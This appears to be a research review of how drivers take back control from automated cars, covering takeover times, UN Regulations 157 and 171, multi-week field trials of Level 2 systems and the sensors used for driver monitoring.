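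### From the alert to steady control

A takeover begins when the car detects that it is approaching something it cannot handle, such as roadworks, bad weather or the end of its operational design domain. It issues a takeover request, usually a sound with a message on a screen. The driver looks up, puts down whatever they are holding, moves their hands to the wheel and their feet to the pedals, and works out what is going on. They then deliberately steer or brake for the first time. The car's speed and position in the lane may take several more seconds to settle.

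These steps overlap, and researchers disagree on where takeover time ends. According to *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a systematic review of 100 articles, the international standard counts up to the start of manual driving. Some studies take this to mean the moment the driver grips the wheel or presses a button. Others wait for the first conscious steering or braking, which they typically detect when the wheel turns more than 2 degrees or the brake pedal moves more than 10 per cent. The review uses the second definition. Drivers put their hands back on the wheel largely by reflex and take about the same time in every situation, so that time is a poor measure of how hard the takeover was.

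Even a deliberate input does not prove that the driver understands the scene. A driver can brake in response to a takeover alert before seeing the lane closure that triggered it. Psychologists distinguish perceiving what is on the road, understanding what it means and predicting what will happen next, and a driver who has just looked up may have done only the first.

The best evidence of this gap comes from the Department for Transport's *Regaining Situational Awareness as a User in Charge* (2025), a study of 97 people in two British driving simulators. Each person made eight short motorway drives. In most, the car drove itself for two to four minutes while the person watched a film or played Tetris on a phone, read a magazine, did a puzzle, drank water or pretended to eat popcorn with cotton balls. The car then prompted them to take over because roadworks lay ahead or a traffic jam had cleared.

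People using phones often took over quickly but carried on with the film or game as they started to drive. These would count as good takeovers if judged by takeover time alone. After the alert, participants looked mainly at the road and the speedometer and rarely checked their mirrors, so they would have been slow to notice a vehicle coming up beside them. Some took more than ten seconds to respond, and even putting the lid back on a pen could delay someone.

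Part of that variation may come from the instructions. The researchers asked people to take over as soon as they felt "ready and safe to do so", and acknowledge that participants interpreted this in different ways. The two sites also measured takeovers differently. At University College London, people took control with the wheel or pedals, while at Loughborough they had to say "Ready to drive" and wait for a researcher to hand over control.

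On real roads, too, drivers put their hands back on the wheel before their attention fully returns to the road. Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues (2026), in *How should drivers’ use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, cite a study by Pipkorn and colleagues in which drivers needed at least 15 seconds before they watched the road ahead as much as they did in ordinary manual driving. By then, most would have been steering for over ten seconds.

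### How long people take

The most widely used average for takeover time, 2.72 seconds, comes from a 2019 meta-analysis in which Zhang and colleagues pooled 520 takeover cases from 129 studies. The averages in those studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, so the pooled average doesn't describe any particular situation well.

The individual experiments that Liang and colleagues collected give a better idea of what makes drivers take over faster or slower. Each row of the table comes from one experiment.

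| What changed | Mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| Time budget (driving at 60 km/h) | 2.1 s with a budget of 3 s; 3.0 s with 7 s; 3.5 s with 11 s; 3.1 s with 15 s |
| Traffic (younger drivers, no other task) | 2.6 s in light traffic; 3.3 s in medium; 3.5 s in heavy |
| Phone conversation (younger drivers, medium traffic) | 3.3 s without; 3.7 s with |
| Age (drivers who were reading) | 3.6 s for younger drivers; 4.3 s for older |
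| Alert (drivers watching a video) | 2.4 s for a visual alert; 2.2 s for a sound; 2.0 s for both |

Drivers respond faster when they have less time. A short takeover time may therefore reflect only how urgent the researchers made the situation, and 2.72 seconds is not a fixed human limit that designers can rely on. Drivers also tend to brake or swerve harder than they need to when time is short.

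Heavy traffic added nearly a second in the experiment shown, probably because the driver had more to check before changing lanes. The older drivers in the table were slower, but another experiment found no significant difference by age, and the meta-analysis found no consistent effect.

The same meta-analysis found that holding a phone or tablet makes people slower to take over on average. This seems to contradict the British finding that phone users took over quickly, but a driver who keeps hold of the phone doesn't take time to put it down. The British results were also mixed, since people watching a film on a phone fixed to the dashboard responded late when roadworks were the reason for the request.

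Fairly consistent evidence shows that adding a sound or a vibration to a visual takeover request helps drivers take over faster, by just under half a second in the experiment shown. That is useful, but small compared with the differences between people, since the standard deviation in most of these experiments was about a second or more.

Takeover times are skewed, with many drivers near the average and a long tail of slow ones. A car that allowed just enough time for the average driver would leave a large share of the others too little time.

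Nearly all of these figures come from simulators, and results from real cars can differ considerably. Favarò and colleagues examined 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers and found averages between 0.83 and 3.10 seconds. Weighted by the number of takeovers, the average is 1.14 seconds, less than half the pooled figure. The drivers were probably test drivers whose job was to watch the road, so their times are a poor guide to how quickly someone reading a magazine would take over. Other on-road studies also recorded faster responses than simulator studies did, and responses got faster with practice.

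The experiment by Bazilinskyy and colleagues suggests another reason for fast responses on the road. Eight Dutch driving assessors, who train the country's driving examiners, sat at a mock driver's station in the back of a car while a hidden professional drove it through real traffic jams as if it were automated. The researchers had told them that the automation was simulated and that they did not have to watch the road while it was on. They mostly watched it anyway, and planned ahead for the next handover. People may at first treat a Level 3 car like a Level 2 car, though eight experts on their first drive cannot show what owners do after a year. If drivers relax later, their takeovers will be slower than early road tests suggest.

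### How much notice is enough

A time budget has to be long enough for the driver to take over and then deal with whatever caused the request. Many experiments allow seven seconds. Gold and colleagues tested that figure in 2013 and found that drivers still had a poor grasp of the situation. Eriksson and Stanton later concluded that seven seconds might be too short for most drivers in real takeovers.

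In the experiments that Liang and colleagues compare, researchers recommended giving drivers 5 to 15 seconds of notice. On average, they recommended about six seconds more than the takeover time, which was 2.65 seconds in this group. By that estimate, drivers need most of that notice after their first input.

More notice is not always better, because a driver who gets a request very early may see nothing wrong and take it for a false alarm. Liang and colleagues therefore argue that outcomes improve as the time budget grows, then get worse once it is needlessly long. They inferred this pattern from studies that measured success in different ways, and nobody has yet established which budget works best. They propose that cars should predict each driver's takeover time and add a buffer, instead of giving everyone the same notice.

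*Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Liang, Kästle and colleagues, 2025), a simulator study from the same group at Delft University of Technology, shows how hard that prediction is. In the study, 57 drivers each faced nine takeovers on a two-lane motorway. The takeovers combined three levels of traffic (0, 10 or 20 vehicles per kilometre) with three versions of a memory task, in which drivers pressed a button whenever a blue box appeared in the right place. The car drove itself for 30 to 60 seconds. Seven seconds before it would have reached a crash blocking the road, it beeped three times and displayed a message, and the driver had to take over and change lanes.

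The researchers analysed 466 takeovers and tested which information best predicted each driver's response. They compared situational awareness (how alert the driver had been and where they had looked) with spare capacity (how capable the driver felt minus how demanding the takeover seemed).

Situational awareness helped most in predicting the quick reactions, cutting the error by about 9 per cent for pressing the button that restores manual control and by about 10 per cent for looking back at the road. Spare capacity made no significant difference to either. For the first conscious steering or braking, spare capacity cut the error by 12 per cent and situational awareness by 6 per cent, but situational awareness did not significantly improve the prediction once the model included spare capacity.

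So a driver who is quick to look up and press the button is not necessarily quick to take real control. This supports the British study's finding with different evidence. It does not prove that low spare capacity causes slow takeovers, because drivers rated themselves after each takeover, and those who had just struggled may have rated themselves lower as a result.

Even with all this information, the best model's predictions of takeover time were off by 0.88 seconds on average. At 50 km/h, a car travels 12 metres in that time. The model also relied on questionnaires that drivers filled in afterwards, which would not be available to a car on the road before it sounded the alert.

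### Telling the driver what the car has seen

If a takeover request doesn't give a reason, the driver has to find it. The Department for Transport study recommends that the display give specific details, because participants seemed unsure where to look. The Dutch assessors also wanted to know why the car was handing back control.

Some designs also show the driver what the car has detected while the automation is running. *With a Little Help From My Car* (2026), a study in *Human Factors*, tested this in complex urban scenes, which few takeover experiments have used. When the car displayed what it had detected, drivers switched the automation off on their own initiative less often and were no slower to respond to takeover requests.

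Fewer interventions are an improvement only if the ones that disappeared were unnecessary. A driver who wrongly believes the car has missed a cyclist may create a danger by grabbing the wheel, and a display can prevent that. But it can also reassure a driver who was right to worry. The Guangzhou experiment by Wang and colleagues, in which the automation failed silently on city streets, linked similar displays to more takeovers when drivers needed to act, which suggests a benefit. The two results are consistent if displays help drivers tell whether the car has detected a hazard. However, neither result shows that displays make takeovers faster, and a display doesn't help a driver who is absorbed in a film and not looking at it.

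*ELI*, a paper on a conversational interface for automated cars, describes other ways to keep drivers informed, such as a steering wheel that pushes back when the driver and the car disagree. It also notes that earlier researchers warned against assuming that a fast response is adequate.

### What UN Regulation 157 requires

UN Regulation 157 contains the main international rules for Level 3 cars. It has been in force since January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations treaty record. It covers Automated Lane Keeping Systems, which keep a car in its lane and control its speed without the driver's help. The original version allowed these systems only up to 60 km/h. The amended text, *UN Regulation No. 157* (United Nations, 2023), raised the limit to 130 km/h.

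The timing of its takeover request, which the regulation calls a transition demand, depends on whether the car can foresee the event. For a planned event, such as a motorway exit, the car must make the request early enough to stop before the exit if the driver does nothing. For an unplanned event, such as roadworks or a load falling off a lorry, it must make the request as soon as it detects the problem.

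The alert must combine a visual signal with a sound or vibration, and it must become more insistent within four seconds. The car keeps driving in the meantime and may slow down. It must also switch off any film or game on its built-in screens. The rule does not cover handheld phones. In the British study, people were least willing to stop what they were doing when they were using one.

If the driver does not take over after the request, the car begins a minimum risk manoeuvre. It turns on its hazard lights and brakes to a stop, normally at no more than 4 m/s², in its own lane unless it can reach a safer place. The car must wait at least ten seconds after the request before starting the manoeuvre, unless the car or the system has a severe failure, but this wait does not guarantee that the driver will be ready.

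The car also has to check that someone is available to respond. It must issue a takeover request if the driver unbuckles the seat belt or leaves the seat for more than a second. It counts the driver as available only if it has detected at least two separate signs in the last 30 seconds, such as blinking, a deliberate head movement or use of the controls. Otherwise, it warns the driver and issues a takeover request within 15 more seconds. In the worst case, a driver could be asleep for about 45 seconds before the request and another ten before the car began to stop. That may be tolerable on a motorway while the car is still driving itself.

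The standard for being available is low, because blinking counts as a sign of availability and a driver engrossed in a film still blinks. The regulation requires more for the handover. When a driver responds to a request by taking hold of the wheel, the car may hand over control only after confirming that they are attentive, for example because they are looking at the road or the mirrors. This check prevents the most careless takeovers, but a driver who looks ahead without understanding the scene can still pass it.

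If avoiding a collision would take braking of 5 m/s² or more, the regulation requires the car to make an emergency manoeuvre by itself, up to full braking. The car then carries on driving. The regulation does not use takeover requests to prevent imminent collisions.

A driver may switch the system on only where pedestrians and cyclists are banned and a physical barrier or gap separates the two directions of traffic. If the car leaves such a road, it must issue a takeover request at once.

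The original text of UNECE's *UN Regulation No 157* (2021) requires the car to avoid a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at up to 5 km/h. Pedestrians are rare on motorways, where one might be a driver who has left a broken-down car, but on a city street the car would have to avoid people crossing many times on every trip, often with its view blocked.

### Ten seconds on a city street

The distance a car travels during the warning is another reason for the road restriction. At 50 km/h, a car covers 13.9 metres every second, so to give ten seconds' notice, the request must start about 139 metres before the hazard. The table also shows how far a pedestrian walks in the same time at 5 km/h.

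| Notice | Car at 30 km/h | Car at 50 km/h | Pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7 s (average takeover time) | 23 m | 38 m | 4 m |
| 7 s (common in experiments) | 58 m | 97 m | 10 m |
| 10 s (before a minimum risk manoeuvre) | 83 m | 139 m | 14 m |

Ten seconds before a collision, a pedestrian may be 14 metres from the point of impact, on the pavement or still inside a shop. A cyclist riding at 15 km/h would be about 42 metres away, perhaps on another street. Very often, they have not yet decided to cross or turn. Better sensors could detect people farther away and around some obstacles, but they cannot detect that decision before it is made.

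Cutting the warning time to the average takeover time does not solve the problem. At 50 km/h, the car would travel 38 metres before the driver touched the brake and another 14 while braking hard, so it would have to predict the conflict 52 metres ahead. About half of drivers would take longer than the average. Drivers would also be braking before they had looked around, in a place where swerving to avoid one person may mean hitting another.

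An adaptive time budget would not help either, because the pedestrian's movements determine how much time the driver has, and the car cannot extend it. The car can only slow down in advance, and it would have to slow to walking pace to give the driver enough time to take over, which is too slow for a useful trip.

The original regulation already reflects this limit on motorways. It required a forward sensor range of at least 46 metres. A car travelling at 60 km/h can stop within about 28 metres if it brakes at 5 m/s², but a driver would have only 2.8 seconds before the car covered the 46 metres. The design therefore relies on the car, rather than the driver, to brake for an obstacle that appears at the edge of that range.

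Some takeover requests are still feasible in a city under this calculation, because the car can detect well in advance that it will reach the edge of its mapped area or a closed street. At 50 km/h, a car whose driver does not respond travels 139 metres during the ten-second wait and about 24 more while stopping gently, or about 163 metres in all. Stopping is also easier at city speeds than on a fast motorway, although a car stopped in its lane could block an ambulance or push cyclists into traffic.

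Such a car would still have to handle every pedestrian and cyclist without help between those planned handovers, and that is most of what a Level 4 car has to do. The human would take over only to continue the journey and would have no part in keeping people on the street safe.

### Drive Pilot, BMW and the permits since

Germany granted the first approval under the regulation in December 2021, to Mercedes-Benz for Drive Pilot. The system first worked at up to 60 km/h in heavy traffic on suitable stretches of German motorway, and a later approval raised the limit to 95 km/h. BMW followed in 2024 with Personal Pilot L3 on its 7 Series, for motorway traffic at up to 60 km/h.

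Both products fit the takeover evidence fairly well, because a traffic jam keeps speeds low and the vehicles ahead and behind limit what can happen. Bazilinskyy and colleagues loosely modelled their experimental alerts on the two systems, with a blue screen while the automation was driving, orange for a non-urgent takeover request and red for an urgent one.

The same limits made the systems hard to sell. Tunnels, roadworks and bad weather end the automation, and some systems also stop working in the dark. Those limited to 60 km/h stop when the traffic jam clears. A driver who hopes to read throughout the commute may have to take over every few minutes.

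Both manufacturers have since paused their systems. Bazilinskyy and colleagues report that companies pausing Level 3 have blamed weak demand, expensive hardware and the narrow range of conditions in which the systems work. At least some describe the pause as temporary and plan either to bring Level 3 back or to go straight to Level 4. Bazilinskyy and colleagues add that frequent takeover requests and the difficulty of keeping drivers suitably engaged contributed to the setback. That is plausible, since a system that keeps interrupting is worth less to its owner. But the companies' stated reasons were commercial, so the pauses are not evidence that drivers were crashing after takeover requests.

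China's industry ministry, by contrast, permitted two Level 3 models in December 2025, one from Changan and one from BAIC's Arcfox brand. They may drive themselves on designated expressways in Chongqing, at up to 50 km/h, and in Beijing, at up to 80 km/h. Although both are large cities, the permits cover only the kind of road on which the European systems operate.

Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports that the ministry is also preparing mandatory national standards with detailed requirements for Level 3 and Level 4, including more user training and information to prevent misuse. *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet* (王, 2026) reported that drafting had finished by late June 2026 and the standard was awaiting approval.

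The Chinese standard builds on new international rules that could eventually bring automated driving into cities. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that the UN forum that writes vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems in general on 24 June 2026. They include UN Regulation 185, which covers cars, buses and lorries, according to the regulation-tracking site GlobalAutoRegs (2026).

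Unlike Regulation 157, the new framework covers complex urban streets as well as motorways. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) gives its expected entry into force as about a month after adoption, while The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gives January 2027. The later date matches the seven months between Regulation 157's adoption and its entry into force.

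Manufacturers will have to use simulations, track tests and road trials to show that, while their system is doing all the driving, it is at least as safe as a competent human driver.

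## How drivers' attention changes over weeks of real use

The silent-failure experiments did not show whether owners grow careless with a car's automation or learn to watch it more closely. Several teams have recorded drivers for weeks in ordinary traffic, and most found more phone use and eating while the automation was on. It is less clear how much of this increase the automation causes.

### Four weeks with a Volvo

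The best-known field trials come from MIT's AgeLab and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by American insurers. The two groups lent volunteers around Boston a 2017 Volvo S90 for four weeks. The car has Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system with which the driver is supposed to keep hold of the wheel.

IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) gave the first results, from ten drivers. At first they were about as attentive with Pilot Assist as without it. After a month they were more than twice as likely to show driver disengagement, defined here as handling a phone or the car's controls, or having both hands off the wheel. IIHS later found errors in how analysts had coded the video, recoded all the Volvo footage and raised the figure to more than three times.

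*Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) reanalysed the data from those ten drivers and added 19 more drivers. Volvo's dealer had updated the cars' software twice without being asked. The first update kept the automated steering on in places where it used to switch off, such as tunnels and motorway exits. The second made the reminder to hold the wheel more insistent. The researchers therefore split the drivers into three groups by date.

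Analysts watched video from a camera above the driver. For each second, they noted whether the driver was using a phone, using the car's screen or buttons, eating, grooming, reaching for something or reading. They noted separately whether both hands were off the wheel. The analysis covers 139 hours on limited-access roads at more than 25 mph (40 km/h). Each cell in the table gives the figure for weeks 1 and 2, then for weeks 3 and 4.

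| | 2016–17 (before the updates) | 2017–18 (after the first) | 2018–19 (after both) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| Hours with Pilot Assist, whole group | 1.6, then 1.0 | 2.4, then 0.6 | 18.0, then 7.9 |
| Time distracted with Pilot Assist | 5.7%, then 18.8% | 7.4%, then 24.7% | 31.8%, then 33.7% |
| Time distracted in manual driving | 12.1%, then 16.8% | 12.8%, then 9.6% | 15.2%, then 18.7% |
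| Both hands off with Pilot Assist | 0.5%, then 6.2% | 0.1%, then 0.0% | 1.5%, then 2.0% |

In the two earlier groups, drivers were at first less distracted with Pilot Assist than without it. By the second fortnight, their distraction with the system on had more than tripled. The 2016–17 drivers handled their phones more and let go of the wheel. The 2017–18 drivers almost never let go, and nearly all of their increase in distraction came from activities like eating and grooming. Reagan and colleagues suggest that news reports about a planned ban on handheld phones in Massachusetts may have discouraged phone use in the later groups.

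IIHS also states in its correction that drivers became 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as they were at the start. That seems to mix up two comparisons. In the 2024 analysis, the odds of taking both hands off were about 17 times those in manual driving, but about ten times those in the first two weeks.

These changes are based on very little driving. In the last two weeks, the ten people in the 2017–18 group used Pilot Assist for a total of 0.6 hours, so their 24.7 per cent is about nine minutes. A few long periods of eating could account for much of that time. In the 2016–17 group, the rise in hands-off driving was statistically significant, but the rise in overall distraction was not.

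All three groups also used Pilot Assist less in the second fortnight. Reagan and colleagues think some people tried it cautiously and then gave it up. If so, the later figures come mostly from drivers who trusted it, and part of the apparent change in behaviour is due to a change in who was using the system.

### Why the 2018–19 drivers were distracted from the start

In the first two weeks, the 2018–19 drivers were distracted for almost a third of the time they used Pilot Assist, about twice as much as when they drove manually. The researchers had not expected this. Besides the software, they had changed the recruitment and the training. These participants drove at least 100 miles a week on highways, and their training emphasized the automation's benefits, whereas earlier drivers had heard more about its limits.

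The journal version of the study, *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2025), suggests that spending a lot of time on highways, where the system works well, may bring on automation complacency sooner.

The hours in the table support this. The 2018–19 drivers used Pilot Assist for about two hours each in the first fortnight, while the other drivers used it for less than 20 minutes each over the whole month. The 2018–19 group may have gone through the same change within days, too quickly for a comparison between fortnights to show it. The trial cannot confirm this, because the training, software and drivers all changed together.

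The figure of about a third counts drivers who held a phone while watching the road as distracted, because the analysts recorded what people did and not where they looked. Across all their driving, the 2018–19 group held a phone for 9 per cent of the time but typed or swiped on it for only 0.5 per cent. They also became more distracted in manual driving as the month went on, and by the second fortnight the difference in distraction between Pilot Assist and manual driving was no longer statistically significant.

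### Learning to answer the reminders

IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes a companion trial in which 14 people who had never used partial automation drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month, covering about 12,000 miles on Autopilot. At the time, Autopilot checked attention only through a sensor that detected turning force on the steering wheel. If the sensor detected no force for a while, the car showed a reminder, then sounded alarms, then slowed to a stop and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

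The drivers triggered 3,858 warnings. In about half, they had a hand on the wheel but weren't moving it enough. They usually responded within about three seconds, and only 72 warnings escalated. Sixteen ended in a lockout, and one person caused 12 of those.

Between the first week and the fourth, first reminders per 1,000 miles rose by 26 per cent, while escalations fell by 64 per cent. Drivers had learned how long they could ignore the road before the car warned them. Video showed them looking away, doing other things and taking both hands off the wheel more often in the seconds around each reminder, and letting go again sooner once it stopped. From warning counts alone, drivers might seem to have become more responsive.

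This is stronger evidence of adaptation than the Volvo trial, because it covers far more driving and shows a skill that people can only learn with practice. However, it comes from only 14 people, and the recordings around reminders do not show how attentive they were the rest of the time.

### Days without automation

Drivers choose when to switch the automation on, which makes comparisons with manual driving hard to interpret. In heavy traffic, for example, they may both turn it off and put their phones down. They would then seem more attentive when driving manually because of the traffic rather than the lack of automation.

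*A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers' Experiences and Behavior Under Partial Vehicle Automation* (Strayer, Cooper and colleagues, 2023) reports a University of Utah study for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety. The researchers lent 30 people with no experience of Level 2 automation a Tesla, Cadillac, Volvo or Nissan to commute in for six to eight weeks. They told the drivers to leave the automation off on one randomly chosen day each week, and compared that day with another in similar weather when drivers could choose whether to use it.

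Drivers texted more and did more side tasks overall with the automation on than when they chose to drive manually. Compared with the automation-free days, only radio listening clearly increased. Drivers also showed more signs of fatigue with the automation on than when they chose to drive manually, but there was no significant difference from the automation-free days.

The drivers used automation less in traffic, roadworks and bad weather, so when they chose to use it probably explains part of the gap. The Volvo trial probably overstates the effect of automation for the same reason, because it compared Pilot Assist with manual driving that people had chosen. Klauer, Dunn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Drivers More Distracted with Level 2 Automated Technologies?*, conclude that drivers tend to shift their attention away from driving when Level 2 is on. One of their comparisons was with times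 when the systems were available but inactive, which again does not establish why drivers had left them off.

The Utah drivers also used their smartphones more every week, but this happened both with and without automation. They may have got used to the car and its cameras. The rise in manual distraction among the 2018–19 Volvo drivers fits that explanation too.

These results do not show that automation is harmless. A study of 30 people could easily miss a modest effect, and texting was slightly more common with automation than on days without it. System warnings became more frequent over the weeks. Some drivers got almost two a minute and silenced them with a light press on the wheel. In surveys, participants said they had become more comfortable letting their minds wander.

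Strayer and colleagues also measured mental effort directly, before and after the weeks of commuting. People drove on two interstates with a researcher beside them and pressed a button each time a device on their forearm buzzed, which happened every three to five seconds. Slower responses mean that driving is taking up more of a person's attention.

| | Manual, before | Automated, before | Manual, after | Automated, after |
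|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-15 (straight) | 431 ms | 476 ms | 419 ms | 439 ms |
| I-80 (winding, through mountains) | 435 ms | 483 ms | 434 ms | 479 ms |

Drivers responded more slowly with the automation on, so supervising it seems to have taken more effort than driving. Weeks of practice cut the difference from 45 to 20 milliseconds on the straight road but hardly changed it on the winding road. Brain recordings showed no significant effect of automation or practice on either road.

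The Utah team takes the slower responses to the buzzer as a sign that people paid more attention to driving. That is possible, but response times don't measure what drivers were concentrating on. A driver trying to work out a dashboard symbol would also respond slowly.

### Where people use Level 2 and how they switch it off

All of these cars belonged to researchers, but *Characterizing Level 2 Automation in a Naturalistic Driving Fleet* (Perez, Terranova and colleagues, 2024), from the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute, covers 191,328 miles of driving in 47 Subarus that belonged to their drivers. Owners used Level 2 on 7 per cent of their trips, but those trips were longer than average, so the automation covered about 15 per cent of the distance. On those trips, it was on for an average of 7 minutes out of 23.

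Where the road type was known, about 74 per cent of the automated distance was on motorways, 25 per cent on trunk, primary and secondary roads, and about 1 per cent on minor and residential streets. The share in towns could be well above 1 per cent, since some of the larger roads run through them. Slow streets also account for a larger share of driving time than of distance.

The researchers recorded 20,043 periods with the automation on. In about 70 per cent of them, the driver accelerated in the two seconds before it went off, and in 17 per cent the driver braked in the three seconds before. They found no case of steering by more than 3.5 degrees. At least 3,000 periods ended with a warning, most often a request for the driver to intervene.

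An owner who accelerates to override the car is acting deliberately, which suggests that many of these endings were routine. But the team did not analyse what drivers were looking at or doing with their phones, so the study provides little evidence about attention. It also does not compare early and late use. Owners drove at least 10 mph over the limit for 28 per cent of the automated distance where the limit was known.

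### What 15,659 takeovers add

A newer dataset, *ADAS-TO* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), contains much more slow driving. It has 15,659 clips from 327 drivers and 22 car brands, recorded between December 2019 and February 2026. Each 20-second clip centres on the moment the automation switched off. The clips come from a comma.ai device mounted on the windscreen. The device can drive many ordinary cars itself or just record while the car's own system drives.

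"Takeover" here means any deactivation of the system. Drivers braked first in 40 per cent of cases, steered first in 25 per cent and accelerated first in 14 per cent. In another 14 per cent, the system switched off without any input from the driver. The contrast with the Subarus is probably due partly to differences in the cars and in how takeovers were counted.

The median speed was 53 km/h, and 56 per cent of takeovers happened between 2 and 60 km/h. Many were therefore probably on city streets, although motorway traffic jams are slow too. City driving also involves more stops, so it produces more takeovers per hour of use.

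Wang, Xu and colleagues wrote rules to separate planned takeovers from forced ones. A takeover counted as planned if the driver went on to turn, change lanes, enter a roundabout or stop for a light or stop sign. Forced takeovers included those caused by a vehicle too close ahead, a sharp curve or faded lane markings. Four experts checked 500 clips and agreed with the rules 84 per cent of the time. The experts judged that almost a quarter of the takeovers classed as forced under the rules were planned.

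The data therefore show intersections mainly as places where drivers deliberately take back control. The paper does not report what share of all takeovers were planned rather than forced, and it does not count pedestrians or cyclists.

Most takeovers were calm. When the car was closing on a vehicle ahead, the median time to collision was 14.9 seconds. The researchers classed 285 cases as critical because a collision was less than 3 seconds away at current speeds or the car was less than 0.8 seconds behind the one in front. Of these, 112 qualified only because the car was following closely, which is risky but not always a near miss.

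This method depends on detecting a vehicle ahead, so braking for a child on an otherwise empty street would usually not count as critical. The 285 cases are therefore a poor guide to the danger for people outside the car, even though the dataset probably covers a lot of city driving.

In 59 per cent of the critical cases, an AI model found a clue in the video, such as brake lights ahead or a red traffic light, that was visible at least three seconds before the takeover. An attentive driver could often have acted sooner. But the model was already searching for a hazard, and drivers who saw the same brake lights may have waited for the car to slow down, as many did in the silent-failure experiments. The cameras faced only forwards, so the clips don't show which drivers were looking at the road.

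The drivers are also unusual. Many are enthusiasts who fitted the device to their own car, and ten of them supplied 40 per cent of the clips.

Drivers can also take over out of real concern when measurements show no immediate danger. *InterScenes* (2026), a dataset from automated test vehicles with safety drivers, includes takeovers in which the driver stepped in with plenty of room left because they expected the situation to get worse. In others, the gap was already small. In takeovers that arose from interactions with other road users, the median of the shortest time to collision was about 1 second, compared with 3 seconds in ordinary interactions. Owners may step in early less often than safety drivers do.

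### Attention in town

The Volvo and Utah studies filmed drivers but analysed only limited-access roads. The Subaru and ADAS-TO studies include city driving but did not measure attention. Together, they provide little direct evidence about drivers' attention after a month of using Level 2 on city streets.

Frequent users of automation seem the most likely to use it in town. Perez and colleagues cite a Swedish study by Orlovska and colleagues in which heavy users of Volvo's system used it at lower speeds and on quieter roads than occasional users did. They also cite a survey of 386 Tesla owners in which the more frequent users reported using Autopilot on urban roads as well as freeways. If practice makes people less watchful, the drivers who use automation in town may be those whose attention has declined most.

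The Utah results give some reason to expect the opposite. Drivers there used automation less when conditions were difficult, and on the winding road supervising it took as much effort after weeks of practice as before. A busy street might hold their attention in the same way. But traffic and curves on an interstate are weak evidence of how drivers respond to children and bicycles, and drivers may stop finding the street difficult as they get used to it. In the ADAS-TO clips, people often took control to turn or to stop at a light. A system that handles turns and traffic lights removes those routine reasons to take over, so its driver could cross a district without touching the controls.

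## How cars check that the driver is paying attention

When a driver isn't touching the controls, the car has little information about whether they are watching for cyclists or asleep. Cars with Level 2 automation therefore have a driver monitoring system, which uses sensors to estimate whether the driver is attentive and issues alerts when the driver seems inattentive. The sensors measure the driver's hands, head and eyes, but not whether the driver is thinking about the road.

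### What each sensor detects and misses

Early systems estimated the driver's attention from how the car moved. According to *Driver Fatigue and Attention Monitoring*, a report by the British transport research organisation TRL, the first such system in a production car was Volvo's Driver Alert. It used a forward-facing camera to detect changes in lane position that suggested drowsiness or inattention. Many later systems detect steering movements typical of a tired driver, and the EU now requires fatigue monitoring in all new cars, vans, buses and lorries. These methods work poorly with Level 2 automation, because the car does most of the steering and can stay in its lane while the driver sleeps.

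A torque sensor, like the one in the IIHS trial of the Tesla Model 3, measures the twisting force on the steering wheel. It often misses a relaxed hand and can mistake an object for a hand. Mütze (2024), in *New Driver Monitoring Requirements for Assisted Driving*, notes that in some cars a weight attached to the wheel registers as a hand.

A capacitive steering wheel has a conductive layer in the rim and detects the small electrical change when a hand touches it. It picks up a light touch that a torque sensor would miss, although thick gloves can interfere. It can't detect whether the driver is looking at the road or at a phone in the other hand. Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for new cars in Europe, gives no points for hands-on monitoring to cars that rely on torque alone (*Assisted Driving Highway & Interurban Assist Systems Protocol*, 2026).

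Cameras aimed at the driver's face provide most of the other measurements. The simplest is head pose, the direction the face is pointing. Head pose can show when a driver turns their head to look at something, which engineers call an "owl" movement. It misses "lizard" movements, in which only the eyes move, such as when a driver reads a phone held against the steering wheel.

Gaze tracking estimates where the eyes are pointing, so it can detect both head turns and lizard movements, in which the eyes move but the head stays still. It needs a clear view of the eyes, which dark sunglasses, a cap, a long fringe or a hand at the top of the wheel may block. Some systems then use head pose instead and miss lizard movements.

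Cameras can also measure how far the eyelids are open and how long they stay closed. This is good evidence of sleep but weaker evidence of drowsiness, since a very tired person may keep their eyes open. How wide people's eyes open also varies, and Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026) requires monitoring to work for drivers whose eyelids are anywhere from 6 to 12 millimetres apart when they are alert.

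Phones are hard to detect directly, so software often infers phone use from repeated looks at places where people hold phones. This is difficult when the phone is near the windscreen, almost in line with the road. A camera that covers only the face also can't tell whether the driver's hands are free. IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024) describes tests of hands-free systems in which engineers held a foam block about the size of a phone. Ford's systems came closest to meeting all the monitoring requirements, but they did not detect that the driver's hands were full.

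Combining sensors fills some of these gaps, but a driver can pass every check while thinking about something else. Mütze, of the European Transport Safety Council, supports camera monitoring but raises the same objection to it. Many of the drivers who crashed in the Volvo test-track experiment would have passed even a better camera's attention check.

### From the first reminder to a locked-out system

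If a driver keeps looking away, the car goes through a series of increasingly forceful alerts. UN Regulation 171 sets the latest time for each step in countries that apply it, including EU members. It covers Driver Control Assistance Systems (DCAS), the regulatory name for a category of Level 2 systems. The original text, available on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, allows the following sequence at speeds above 10 km/h:

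1. After five seconds of looking away, the driver gets an "eyes on" request, normally a visual message with a sound or vibration.
2. Three seconds later, the request becomes more intense and must include a sound or vibration.
3. Within another five seconds, the car tells the driver to take over the steering, or both steering and speed, without assistance.
4. No later than ten seconds after the alert became more intense, the car begins to bring itself to a safe stop.

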